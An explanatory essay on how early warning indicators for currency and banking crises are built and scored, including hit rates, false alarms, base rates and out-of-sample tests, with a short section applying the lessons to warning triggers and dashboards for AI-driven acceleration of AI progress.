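# Early warning models for financial crises as a template for AI acceleration triggers

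## What a warning signal is and how its record is counted

An early warning model for financial crises follows one or more economic indicators, such as a country's exports or its stock of bank lending, and gives a signal whenever an indicator crosses a set threshold. The signal means that a crisis may follow within a stated period. Economists built a series of these models in the second half of the 1990s, prompted first by Mexico's crisis of 1994 and then by the Asian crisis of 1997, and central banks still watch similar indicators. In the 2020s, people worried about a lasting speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems themselves began to ask for warning signs of it. They can learn from the financial models because economists have been counting those models' hits and misses for more than 25 years.

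### What counts as a crisis

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's money faster than its central bank can comfortably buy it back. Either the exchange rate falls or the bank spends down its foreign reserves defending it. In Thailand, the standard example, speculators first attacked the baht's link to the dollar around March 1997, and within months Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Malaysia all had to devalue (Chui, 2002, *Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises*).

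A model needs a more exact definition of a crisis. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the best known of the early systems, and *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) gives its definition. Each month, the percentage fall in the currency is added to the percentage fall in reserves, with weights that keep either from dominating the sum. A crisis is a month in which this sum exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far a series typically strays from its average). Including reserves lets the sum capture attacks on the currency that the central bank successfully resisted.

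The cut-off is arbitrary, and it affects which months count as crises. Chui computed a similar index for Thailand twice with a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations, once on data up to 1995 and once on data up to 1999. The turmoil of the later years doubled the standard deviation and raised the crisis threshold from 3.7 to 9. As a result, November 1984 and February 1985 no longer counted as crises.

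Identifying banking crises takes even more judgement. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, require both clear distress in the banking system, such as runs, heavy losses or closures, and a large official response. They call the response large if the authorities used at least three of six measures, which include freezing deposits, nationalising major banks and spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks. If losses are very severe, they count the episode as a crisis even without a large response. They count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Angola's crisis, which they date to 2015, is typical of the recent ones. The oil price fell sharply from late 2014, and the damage spread from the wider economy to the banks.

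Laeven and Valencia's list of systemic banking crises does not include the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. But official lending to American banks peaked at about 1% of the system's liabilities, below the 5% that Laeven and Valencia require, and repairing the banks cost the taxpayer nothing. If a model had signalled a systemic banking crisis in the United States in 2022, the signal would therefore count as a false alarm.

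### Why the notice has to be long

Borio and Lowe, in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, put the typical loss of output from a banking crisis at a double-digit percentage of GDP. A loss that large would justify some effort at prediction, but a prediction is useful only if it leaves time to act.

Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, want the signal at least one and a half to two years before a crisis, to allow for several delays. Statistics arrive late, and policymakers tend to watch a trend for a while before they act on it. If they then raise the countercyclical capital buffer (extra capital that regulators make banks hold in good times and may release in bad ones), banks get a year to comply. Acting late can be worse than not acting, since banks that must find extra capital as a crisis begins may cut their lending when that does the most harm. For this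 reason, Coudert and Idier look for warnings one to three years ahead.

A signal can also come too soon. Booms are popular, so a regulator who restrains one for six years with no crisis to justify it will lose support long before the crisis comes. Drehmann and Juselius allow a signal to come at most five years before a crisis.

A signal counts as correct only if the event occurs within a set period after it, called the warning window. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set this window at 24 months. A companion paper, *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, acknowledges that the scoring does not distinguish a signal that comes a year before the crisis from one that comes a month before, when hardly any remedy would still work.

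### The four outcomes

Every month in the record falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the indicator gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within the window. In an invented example, ten countries are each followed for 100 months and have five crises between them. The 24 months before each crisis count as pre-crisis, so 120 of the 1,000 months are pre-crisis and the other 880 are calm.

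| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 72 (good signals) | B = 88 (false alarms) | 160 |
| No signal | C = 48 (missed crisis periods) | D = 792 (correct silence) | 840 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis months in which the indicator gave a signal, A/(A+C), which here is 72 out of 120, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of calm months in which it gave a signal, B/(B+D), which is 88 out of 880, or 10%. Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate gives the noise-to-signal ratio, which must be below 1 for the indicator to be informative. Precision is the share of signals that a crisis followed, A/(A+B), which is 72 out of 160, or 45%. The base rate is the share of all months that are pre-crisis months, (A+C)/(A+B+C+D), which is 12%.

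This indicator is useful, since a signal should raise the estimated chance of a crisis within two years from the 12% base rate to 45%. Most of its signals are still false, even though it gives a false alarm in only one calm month out of ten, because there are many more calm months than months that precede a crisis.

People often confuse hit rate with precision. Berg and Pattillo print the formula for the hit rate under a column that reports precision, evidently by mistake, while Chui gives the correct formula. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann warn against the confusion in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), written at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Even if an indicator crossed its threshold before 66% of past crises, crossing it again does not mean there is a 66% chance of a crisis. For the indicators in their sample, the chance is around 50%.

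The base rate explains much of the gap. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If crises were ten times rarer, so that the 120 pre-crisis months were spread among 10,000, the invented indicator, with *h* still at 60% and *f* at 10%, would still give 72 good signals, but it would also give 988 false ones. Its precision would fall from 45% to just under 7%. For rare events, then, a low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that a given signal is probably correct.

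Overall accuracy, the share of months the rule gets right, is a poor guide for the same reason. The invented indicator is right in 864 months out of 1,000, while a rule that never gave a signal would be right in 880.

Published records may not be directly comparable, because some papers count crises and others count months. Aldasoro and colleagues count a crisis as predicted if the indicator crossed its threshold at least once in the preceding three years, which is a much easier test than counting by month. If each of the five invented crises had at least one signal in that window, the hit rate would be 100% by their method and 60% by month.

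The other problem is that not everything in cell B is a mistake. If the window is three years, a signal five years before a real crisis is counted there. Chui points out that a successful warning can be too, because if the authorities act on it and prevent the crisis, the record shows a false alarm. The table doesn't show how many of the 88 are cases like these, so a high count in B is weaker evidence against an indicator than it looks. This argument deserves limited weight, though, because it could also be used to defend a worthless indicator.

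The choice of threshold depends partly on the user's preferences. Lowering it increases both A and B. Chui suggests that an investment bank mostly wants to predict a particular country's next crisis accurately, whereas a government, which aims to prevent crises, can tolerate more false alarms and may prefer a lower threshold.

### How a good record can mislead

All these figures depend on which crises the modeller counted. The modeller tries out indicators on past crises and adjusts thresholds until the signals match what happened. In-sample fit is how well the signals match those same crises. An out-of-sample test applies the finished rule to crises that were not used to choose its indicators or thresholds.

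In-sample fit nearly always makes a model look better than it is, mainly because of luck. By Chui's count, the studies of currency crises published before the Asian crisis had tried 46 variables between them. If all 46 were useless and each had a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by accident, two or three would still look good. Such accidents are more likely because crises are few, and Berg and Pattillo call the danger acute. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* attributes part of the field's repeated out-of-sample failures to fitting a model to one crisis, or a group of similar ones, with indicators picked after the fact.

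A rule that fits past crises can fail later for reasons other than luck. The causes of crises may change, so a rule drawn from countries that restricted capital flows may not hold once money can cross borders freely. People also react to the rule. Berg and Pattillo note that a successful warning system might stop working after publication, because governments and lenders would start to act on its signals.

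A proper out-of-sample test must also use only information that was available at the time. Suppose an economist in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, was setting thresholds with a 24-month window to give policymakers notice. She would have had to leave out the two most recent years of indicator readings, those after April 1995, because she could not yet know whether a crisis would follow within 24 months of each one.

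A model can pass all these tests and still fail in use, because the figures available at the time may later be revised, sometimes by a lot. In June 2000, the Bank of Thailand raised its estimate of the country's external debt from around $70 billion to more than $90 billion. Real-time data are the figures as they stood on the day of the decision, before any such revision. A test on revised data gives the model information that nobody had that day. Revisions can also change which indicators seem to work. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart had found 13 useful indicators, but Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise and found that only 8 held up, which they attributed partly to data revisions.

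Many indicators measure how far a series stands above its long-run trend. A trend estimated today for 2005 is partly shaped by what happened in 2008. Aldasoro and colleagues avoid this by calculating the trend from past values only, but this does not remove the effect of later revisions to the data.

### AI acceleration, triggers and dashboards

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI systems, such as writing code and running experiments. AI acceleration is a lasting rise in the pace of AI progress caused by that automation. Automation could happen without acceleration. For example, a company might hand most of its programming to AI but advance no faster because it lacked computing power. In July 2025, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, brought together experts, who disagreed on whether progress was more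 likely to speed up or level off. The workshop report still urges governments to prepare, because in the extreme scenario progress becomes dramatically faster and the resulting systems pose extreme risks. Governments would want a warning for much the same reason bank regulators do, which is that safeguards take time to put in place. But a clear warning may not be possible, according to the report. Experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new data differently, and the extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or rule out.

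A government's response to a warning signal depends on what it has committed itself to do. A trigger is a threshold that, when crossed, sets off an action agreed beforehand. A dashboard is a set of indicators published for people to judge, with no automatic consequence. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the credit gap (the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its long-run trend) as the "trigger variable" for the countercyclical capital buffer. Their own table of countries, with its red and amber cells, is closer to a dashboard, because nobody has to act on a red cell and they present it as a first step towards closer analysis. For AI, a law requiring a developer to halt a training run once AI systems did more than a fixed share of the developer's research would be a trigger, while a quarterly government bulletin listing those shares would be a dashboard. A false alarm in the bulletin would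 take up a few weeks of analysts' time, but under the law it would stop a harmless project, so anyone proposing a trigger has to show much higher precision than someone compiling a bulletin.

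## 1996–2000: the signals approach to currency and banking crises

In the mid-1990s, people who wanted warning of a crisis in an emerging economy mostly watched its credit rating and the extra interest that lenders charged it. Neither gave much warning of the 1997 Asian crisis. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest rating agencies, made almost no downgrades of the worst-hit countries in the 18 months before the crisis. The extra interest was flat or falling in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. The book suggests that one reason was that lenders had poor figures. South Korea, for example, had lent some of its foreign reserves to commercial banks, so the official total overstated what it could spend on defending its currency. Lenders may also have expected a rescue, in which case the interest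 rate reflected the rescuer's finances more than the borrower's.

The signals approach replaces these market opinions with a fixed rule for reading economic statistics. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart based it on crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the first version of *Leading indicators of currency crises* on 1 July 1997, the same month Thailand gave up the baht's link to the dollar.

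### From raw statistics to a signal

The method starts from a list of crises. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt the system at the US Federal Reserve and gives the formula for the monthly index of pressure on a currency:

$$\text{pressure}_t = \%\Delta e_t - \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_r}\,\%\Delta r_t$$

Here *e* is the price of a dollar in local currency (for some European countries, the price of a German mark), *r* is the country's foreign reserves, and the two sigmas are the standard deviations of their percentage changes. The ratio of sigmas weights the two parts so that neither dominates. The original cut-off for a crisis is three standard deviations above the mean. Countries with hyperinflation get a separate index for the months when inflation over the previous six months exceeded 150%. Otherwise, a few extreme months would raise the cut-off so high that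 ordinary devaluations would not count as crises.

Edison lowered the cut-off to 2.5 standard deviations because this brought her list closer to the original one. For Mexico, she gets crises in September 1976, February 1982, December 1982 and December 1994, which match the usual history. Malaysia's list shrinks when later data are added, as Thailand's does in Chui's calculation. Malaysia has five crises on data up to April 1995 but only one, in July 1997, on data up to 1999.

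The modellers measure most of the 15 monthly indicators as a percentage change over 12 months, which removes seasonal swings and makes countries easier to compare. For the real exchange rate, which turned out to be the best indicator, they measure how far it is from its own trend. The real exchange rate is the exchange rate adjusted for inflation at home and abroad. If a country fixes its currency to the dollar while its prices rise faster than American ones, its exports become steadily more expensive and its currency becomes overvalued.

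Modellers use theory to decide whether a rise or a fall in each indicator is a warning sign. Falling exports are a bad sign, and so is bank credit that grows much faster than the economy. For a few indicators, theory supports either direction. The gap between the rates banks charge borrowers and pay savers may widen before a crisis because loans are going bad, or narrow because banks have to offer savers more to stop them moving their money abroad.

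How far an indicator must move before it counts as a signal depends on the country. Kaminsky explains in *Currency and Banking Crises* (2000) that a 30% fall in share prices may be normal in a small, volatile stock market but a sign of serious trouble in a rich country. The modellers therefore set each indicator's threshold at the same percentile of every country's own history. For reserves, Edison uses the worst 10% of months, which means a fall over a year of more than 9.2% in Thailand, 22.2% in South Korea and 49.5% in Mexico. A 25% fall would therefore be a signal in Thailand and South Korea but not in Mexico.

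The last step is to choose the percentile. The modeller tries the worst 10% of months, then the worst 11% and so on (Edison stops at 20%). For each candidate, she fills in the four cells of the table for all countries together, using the 24-month warning window, and calculates the noise-to-signal ratio. She keeps the percentile with the lowest ratio, so the ratio determines the balance between false alarms and missed crises.

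Minimising the noise-to-signal ratio tends to favour strict thresholds. In Edison's replication, nine of the 14 indicators ended up at 10%, the strictest percentile she allowed, so a wider search might have picked even stricter ones. Strict thresholds limit the hit rate. In Edison's example, a country with 300 months of data and four crises has 96 pre-crisis months. If only the worst 10% of months can give a signal, there are at most 30 signals, and the hit rate cannot exceed 31% even if all of them are correct. In Kaminsky's figures for currency crises, the real exchange rate has a hit rate of 27% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Its ratio is excellent because it rarely gives a signal in calm times, but it also gives no signal in nearly three-quarters of pre-crisis months. Later researchers scored thresholds in ways that give missed crises more weight.

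For banking crises, Kaminsky changed the window to count a signal as correct if it comes between 12 months before the crisis begins and 12 months after. She argues that the first bank closures often do not look like a general crisis at the time and that the worst comes later. That may be a fair description of banking crises, but this window means that some of the "early" warnings in her banking results came after the crisis had begun.

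### The record on 87 currency and 29 banking crises

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) give the fullest results in *Early Warning System*, the notes to the third chapter of their book. They added five countries to the original 20 and scored the 15 indicators on 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. In the table below, the gain is precision minus the base rate, in percentage points, and measures how much a signal should change one's estimate of the risk of a crisis.

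| Indicator | Currency: noise-to-signal ratio | Precision (%) | Gain | Banking: noise-to-signal ratio | Precision (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.22 | 62.1 | 35.2 | 0.35 | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| Stock prices | 0.46 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 0.46 | 23.4 | 11.2 |
| Exports | 0.51 | 42.4 | 15.0 | 0.68 | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| Broad money / reserves | 0.51 | 42.3 | 14.9 | 0.84 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
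| Output | 0.57 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 0.54 | 17.3 | 7.2 |
| Excess money | 0.57 | 40.1 | 12.3 | 0.88 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Reserves | 0.58 | 38.9 | 12.2 | 0.92 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Money multiplier | 0.59 | 39.2 | 11.6 | 0.46 | 18.3 | 9.0 |
| Domestic credit / GDP | 0.68 | 35.6 | 8.3 | 0.89 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Terms of trade | 0.74 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 1.01 | 11.6 | −0.1 |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 32.0 | 5.5 | 0.68 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
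| Imports | 0.87 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 1.75 | 6.0 | −4.1 |
| Real interest rate gap with abroad | 1.00 | 26.1 | −0.1 | 0.73 | 15.6 | 3.7 |
| Lending rate / deposit rate | 1.32 | 24.4 | −4.8 | 1.48 | 8.3 | −3.5 |
| Bank deposits | 1.32 | 22.3 | −5.2 | 0.73 | 12.9 | 3.1 |

The indicators predicted currency crises respectably well. A signal from the real exchange rate raised the chance of a crisis within two years from 27% to 62%, and 11 of the 15 indicators added at least five percentage points to the base rate. (Reinhart and her co-authors write ten, but their table shows 11.) Banking crises were much harder to predict. The best indicator had a precision of only 24%, and 11 of the 15 added less than five percentage points. Reinhart and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of banking crises, which makes patterns hard to find, and partly to the judgement involved in dating them.

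The real exchange rate and stock prices are the two best indicators for both kinds of crisis, but some others are useful for only one. The ratio of broad money (cash and bank deposits) to foreign exchange reserves compares the money people could try to convert into foreign currency with the foreign currency available to meet that demand. It ranks fourth for currency crises but has little value for banking crises. The money multiplier, which is broad money divided by the base money issued by the central bank, does better for banking crises. Reinhart and colleagues trace this to financial liberalisation. When a government deregulates its banks, it usually cuts the reserves they must hold, and lending can then grow quickly.

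The notes also give the share of crises that had at least one signal in the window, but a high share proves little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates gave a signal for every banking crisis in its sample, and the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) did so for 92%. Yet the terms of trade have a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.01, so their signals were no more common before crises than in calm times. An indicator that gave signals at random in one month out of ten would give at least one in a 24-month window with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%, if each month were independent. Signals actually cluster, because consecutive 12-month changes share 11 months, so random signals would occur in the window for fewer than 92% of crises.

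Some of the best predictors of banking crises were not among the 15 monthly series. Reinhart and colleagues tested eight annual indicators and found that short-term capital inflows relative to GDP had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.38 and a gain of 18.5 points, a larger gain than any monthly indicator achieved. Foreign direct investment had no predictive value for either kind of crisis. They also cite Rojas-Suarez, who applied the same method to the balance sheets of individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The gap between a bank's lending and deposit rates had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28, although the similar national indicator was useless. Capital relative to risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of a bank's safety, did worst, at 2.86.

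Their treatment of short-term debt is less convincing. They list short-term foreign debt as a share of reserves for ten countries in mid-1997 and note that every country above 100% had suffered financial turmoil in recent years. South Korea stood at 300%, Indonesia at 160% and Thailand at 107%. But Malaysia, at 55%, and the Philippines, at 66%, were also hit in 1997. The indicator had also attracted attention because of those crises, so the list cannot be used to test it.

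### Why rare crises make signals less reliable

The noise-to-signal ratio is closely linked to precision. In the earlier formula, *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Dividing the top and bottom by *hb* leaves only the base rate and the noise-to-signal ratio, *N* = *f*/*h*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{1}{1 + N\,\dfrac{1-b}{b}}$$

The formula closely matches the table's precision figures for the real exchange rate. For currency crises, the base rate is 62.1 − 35.2 = 26.9% and *N* is 0.22, so the formula gives a precision of 62.6%, compared with 62.1% in the table. For banking crises, the base rate is 9.9% and *N* is 0.35, so the formula gives 23.9%, compared with 24.0%. The differences come from rounding in the published ratios.

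Stock prices show the effect of rarity alone. Their ratio is 0.46 for both kinds of crisis, so they separate dangerous months from calm ones equally well. But their precision drops from 48% for currency crises to 23% for banking crises, because the base rate in their sample drops from 29% to 12%. Rarity also accounts for most of the decline in the real exchange rate's precision. If its ratio had been 0.22 for banking crises, as it was for currency crises, its precision would still have been only 33%.

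The same relation is easier to use when written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{N}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by 1/*N*, whatever the initial odds. For the real exchange rate and currency crises, that factor is about 4.5. This raises a 27% chance of a crisis to more than 50%, but a 1% chance to only about 4%.

For a signal to be right more often than wrong, *N* must be below *b*/(1 − *b*). At a base rate of 10%, roughly that of banking crises, the ratio must be below 0.11, and the best in the table is 0.35. At a base rate of 1%, signals must be more than 99 times as frequent before the event as in calm times. Someone designing a warning for a rare event who has a rough estimate of its base rate can therefore calculate, before collecting any data on an indicator, how good that indicator has to be.

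### Combining the indicators

A government watching 15 indicators will often see some giving signals and others not. Kaminsky tried four ways of combining them. The simplest counts the signals in a given month. The second counts extreme signals double. The third counts an indicator if it has given a signal in the current month or any of the previous eight, because an economy in which exports collapse in March and share prices in May has two problems even if the signals never occur in the same month.

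The fourth version worked best. Kaminsky weights each signal by the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio and adds up the results:

$$I_t = \sum_j \frac{S_{j,t}}{N_j}$$

*S* is 1 if indicator *j* gives a signal in month *t* and 0 otherwise. She leaves out indicators whose ratio is 1 or more. With the rounded ratios in her table for currency crises, signals from the real exchange rate (0.2), exports (0.4) and stock prices (0.4) add up to 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 10. Signals from three weaker indicators, the money multiplier (0.7), capital flight (0.9) and short-term debt (0.9), add up to 3.7.

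These sums can't be read directly as probabilities. If the indicators were independent, two signals would multiply the odds of a crisis, but Kaminsky adds their weights, and an indicator that gives no signal doesn't change the total. She estimates probabilities from past data by taking all the months in which the composite lay within a certain range and calculating the share that fell in a crisis window. A composite of 10 falls in the range from 9 to 12, where the probability of a currency crisis was 65%. A composite of 3.7 corresponds to 21%, which is below the base rate of 29%. Above 15, the probability was 96%. For banking crises, the probability never exceeded 37%.

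The 96% is less reliable than it looks, because Kaminsky derived it from the same crises she had used to set the thresholds and weights. When Edison repeated the exercise with 28 countries and a slightly different set of indicators, her highest probability was 51%, when her composite was between 10 and 11. The probability fell to 29% between 11 and 12, then rose to 50% above 12. The true probability of a crisis is unlikely to fall and rise like this as distress increases, so each figure is probably based on only a few months. Edison adds that counting the months just after a crisis as calm also lowers the probabilities, because the economy is still in trouble then and many indicators are still giving signals.

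Kaminsky also measured how much the composite improved on a naive forecast that always gives the base rate. Her score is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), averaged over months, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In the months before currency crises, the naive forecast scores 1.008, the real exchange rate alone 0.979 and the composite 0.862. In calm months, the scores are 0.173, 0.115 and 0.110. Combining indicators thus helped mainly in the run-up to crises, when the real exchange rate too often gave no signal. On average, the composite put the chance of a currency crisis at 39% before one occurred and at 19% in calm times. For banking crises, the averages were 17% and 8%. These probabilities can help decide which countries to examine more closely, but a finance minister would struggle to justify painful measures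 with them.

### The authors' case for the method

When Reinhart and colleagues added the five new countries, the ranking of the indicators barely changed. Most kept the same place, and none moved by more than two. The researchers concluded that the indicators would probably perform about as well, relative to each other, in countries outside the sample. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that the indicators fitted past crises by luck, because 20 of the 25 countries were in both samples and the rankings were bound to be similar.

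Edison's replication is a somewhat harder test because she collected the data and dated the crises afresh. With the original 20 countries, she found the same top three indicators for currency crises: the real exchange rate, exports, and broad money relative to reserves. Her ratio for the real exchange rate was 0.22, close to the original 0.19. Results for lower-ranked indicators were less stable. The real interest rate gave at least one signal before 89% of crises in the original study, but 37% in Edison's. Only seven of her 14 indicators gave a signal before at least half of the crises, compared with 13 in the original. She suspects the differences came from revisions to the IMF's statistics, which she downloaded nearly two years later, and from how the two studies handled missing data. The evidence for the few best indicators is therefore much stronger than for the full list of 15.

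The signals approach has no standard statistical test to separate skill from luck. *Predicting Financial Crises*, a later paper, gives this as the reason academic economists were slow to accept it. The paper supplies a test using bootstrapping, which means generating many artificial datasets, in this case to show what results would look like if indicators and crises were unrelated. It concludes that earlier applications of the approach had produced economically meaningful results.

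A rule based on old crises can only work if new ones resemble them. Kaminsky argued that the Asian crises did, although many commentators claimed after 1997 that they were of a new kind that nobody could have forecast. She compared Asia with Latin America before its debt crisis of 1982. In both regions, governments had deregulated their banks without supervising them properly, foreign money had poured in, and credit, share prices and property prices had soared. Then conditions abroad worsened and the money left. Unlike the Latin American governments, the Asian ones were not running large deficits, and Asian companies carried far more debt. She considered the weakness of the banks the clearest parallel. She made an exception for Indonesia, where few of her indicators behaved unusually. The trouble there seems to have come from the debts of private companies, which she did not track.

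She argues more broadly that crises rarely strike healthy economies, and she found that almost none followed a single bad shock. She counted the indicators that had signaled in the current month or the previous eight. The average was 5.6 before currency crises and 3.3 in calm times. For banking crises, the averages were 7.1 and 4.1.

In the same data, the number of signals rose only slightly over the 24 months before a crisis, and the last six months looked much like the first six. A policymaker could learn from the indicators that a country was fragile, but not whether a crisis was two months or two years away. Kaminsky did not claim that the indicators could predict timing, and Reinhart and colleagues begin their chapter on the Asian crisis by accepting that the timing of crises will probably remain elusive.

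## 1997–2005: the first tests on crises the models had not seen

The Asian crisis of 1997 came soon after several teams published models for predicting currency crises, so economists could test those models on events that nobody had used to build them. Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the IMF, asked what a forecaster relying on the models in late 1996 would have learned about the year ahead. Their test was out of sample in two ways, because they estimated the models on data from before the crisis and the models' inventors had also chosen the variables before it.

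### Three models from before the crisis

Berg and Pattillo tested the signals model of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart and two other models, both published in 1996. Frankel and Rose estimated the yearly probability of a currency crash in more than 100 developing countries from 16 variables at once, including the make-up of each country's foreign debt. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco tried to explain why some of 20 emerging economies suffered more than others after Mexico's devaluation of December 1994. Only the signals model was designed for forecasting, so it had an advantage in the test.

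The signals model's thresholds had to be set on data ending in April 1995, because the model gave each signal 24 months to prove right and nobody could yet judge later ones. A longer warning window therefore means setting thresholds on older evidence.

Berg and Pattillo also dropped the five European countries from the original 20 and added eight emerging economies, including South Korea, India and Taiwan. They combined the indicators into a probability of crisis within 24 months, as Kaminsky had done. Then they scored the forecasts for the 23 countries over the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, a total of 460 country-months.

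### The signals model's score

The composite gives a probability, so the user has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a signal. Berg and Pattillo tried two cut-offs.

| | 25% cut-off: crisis followed | 25% cut-off: no crisis | 50% cut-off: crisis followed | 50% cut-off: no crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 31 | 52 | 5 | 1 |
| No signal | 91 | 286 | 117 | 337 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 122 | 338 |

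At the 25% cut-off, the hit rate was 25% (31 of the 122 months that preceded a crisis) and the false-alarm rate was 15% (52 of the 338 other months). Precision was 37% (31 of 83 signals), against a base rate of 27%. A government that acted on every signal would have acted needlessly five times out of eight, and would have had no signal in three-quarters of the months that preceded a crisis. A crisis followed 24% of the months without a signal, only slightly below the base rate.

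The model did better than guessing, since 31 of its 83 signals were correct and about 22 would have been if the signals had been unrelated to crises. In a standard statistical test, the probability of such a strong association arising by chance is 1.4%. That figure is probably too low, because the test treats the 460 country-months as independent. One crisis can turn all 20 of a country's months into pre-crisis months, so the 122 pre-crisis months may come from as few as seven countries.

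The 50% cut-off gave a precision of 83%, the highest in the exercise, but that figure is based on only six signals, and one more error would have cut it to 67%. The hit rate was 4%, so the model gave almost no warning before one of the largest clusters of currency crises of the decade.

At the 25% cut-off, the model was right in 69% of months, but a rule that never gave a signal would have been right in 73%.

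The model was also worse at telling dangerous months from calm ones in the new period than in the data from 1970 to April 1995, although its precision at the 25% cut-off was 37% in both. The hit rate fell from 41% to 25% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 15%, so the noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.61. Precision did not fall because the base rate of crises rose from 18% to 27%. At the old base rate, a ratio of 0.61 would have given a precision of only about 26%. Precision alone can therefore be misleading when comparing a model's record across two periods.

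### Right about South Korea, wrong about Thailand

Investors who expect turmoil but don't know where it will occur need a ranking of countries more than a date. Berg and Pattillo ranked the 23 countries by their average predicted probability in 1996 and compared this with a ranking by peak pressure on each currency in 1997. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, and the forecasts explained 28% of the variation. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This test uses one observation per country, so it avoids the repeated months that make the earlier test's results look better than they are.

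The four Asian countries that counted as crisis cases fared very differently in the ranking:

| Country | Rank by severity in 1997 | Rank predicted by the signals model | Rank predicted with two added indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |

South Korea's estimated risk was above 30% in the first half of 1996, and Malaysia's was generally above 20%. For Thailand and Indonesia, it stayed below 17% throughout the year, no higher than for Argentina and Mexico, which had no crisis. The model thus gave no signal in 1996 for Thailand, where the Asian crisis began. Thailand and Indonesia account for half of the total squared error in the ranking. The model did much better at the bottom of the ranking. India, Bolivia, Uruguay and Israel were joint last, and none was among the 14 countries hit hardest.

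The model's risk estimates were highest for the Philippines and Brazil, at above 30% throughout 1996. Both counted as false alarms under the scoring rules, but neither was a complete mistake. The Philippines ranked eighth out of 23 countries for severity, though it was not hit severely enough to count as a crisis. Brazil devalued in January 1999, one month after the window for a signal in December 1996 had closed.

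Other economists read much the same evidence differently. Furman and Stiglitz applied the signals approach to Asia and concluded that it had not worked well because it gave too many false positives. They also objected to measuring each indicator against a country's own history. If a country's exchange rate has hardly moved for years, even a small rise looks extreme, so the model may give false alarms in countries that have merely been calm. Berg and Pattillo replied that a doctor looking for signs of illness may well ask whether a patient has lost weight, however the patient compares with standard charts. They also checked the data and found that the model did not generally predict too many crises in calm countries. Edison found that her rebuilt version of the system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, despite several weaknesses.

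The model might have done better with two more indicators. Even before 1997, economists commonly watched the current account deficit (roughly, how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there) and the level of broad money relative to reserves. The original paper had left out the deficit and used only the growth of the money ratio. With both added, precision at the 25% cut-off rose from 37% to 40%, the hit rate from 25% to 32%, and the correlation between the rankings to 0.60. Thailand moved up nine places, but Malaysia fell five. At the 50% cut-off, the enlarged model gave no signals.

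In related work, Berg and Pattillo replaced the thresholds with a probit model, a type of regression that estimates the probability of a crisis from the size of all the indicators together. Using the same data, its forecasts were generally better than the threshold model's. They found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold has special significance. A trigger still needs a threshold, but these results suggest that an indicator just above it is not much more alarming than one just below it.

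### Which countries are safe

A model might identify fragile countries but not the date of a crisis because, in theory, a crisis can depend on what investors expect. If they all expect a currency to fall, their selling may bring it down, even though it might have held in the same economy if they had believed it would. Weak economic statistics would then show that a panic could succeed, but not that one was coming.

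Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000), in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, concluded from this that economists should look for conditions under which crises never happen. They defined a crash as a monthly fall in the currency of more than 10% that was also unusually large by the country's recent standards. For each indicator, they found the healthiest reading that had preceded a crash within 12 months and classed anything healthier as safe. For example, if no country with reserves above three times its short-term debt had had a crash within a year, every country above that ratio would count as safe.

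Osband and Van Rijckeghem applied the method to 31 emerging markets between 1985 and 1998 and classed 47% of the calm months as safe or nearly safe. They estimated the risk of a crash within a year of such months at less than 1%. That is much stronger reassurance than the signals model could give, though the two methods define a crisis differently and use different windows. Because the rule was designed to make no mistakes on the crises used to set it, only new crises can test it. They report that it did well on industrial countries and on Brazil's 1999 devaluation, but they expect that a crisis will one day hit a country with better statistics than any country hit before.

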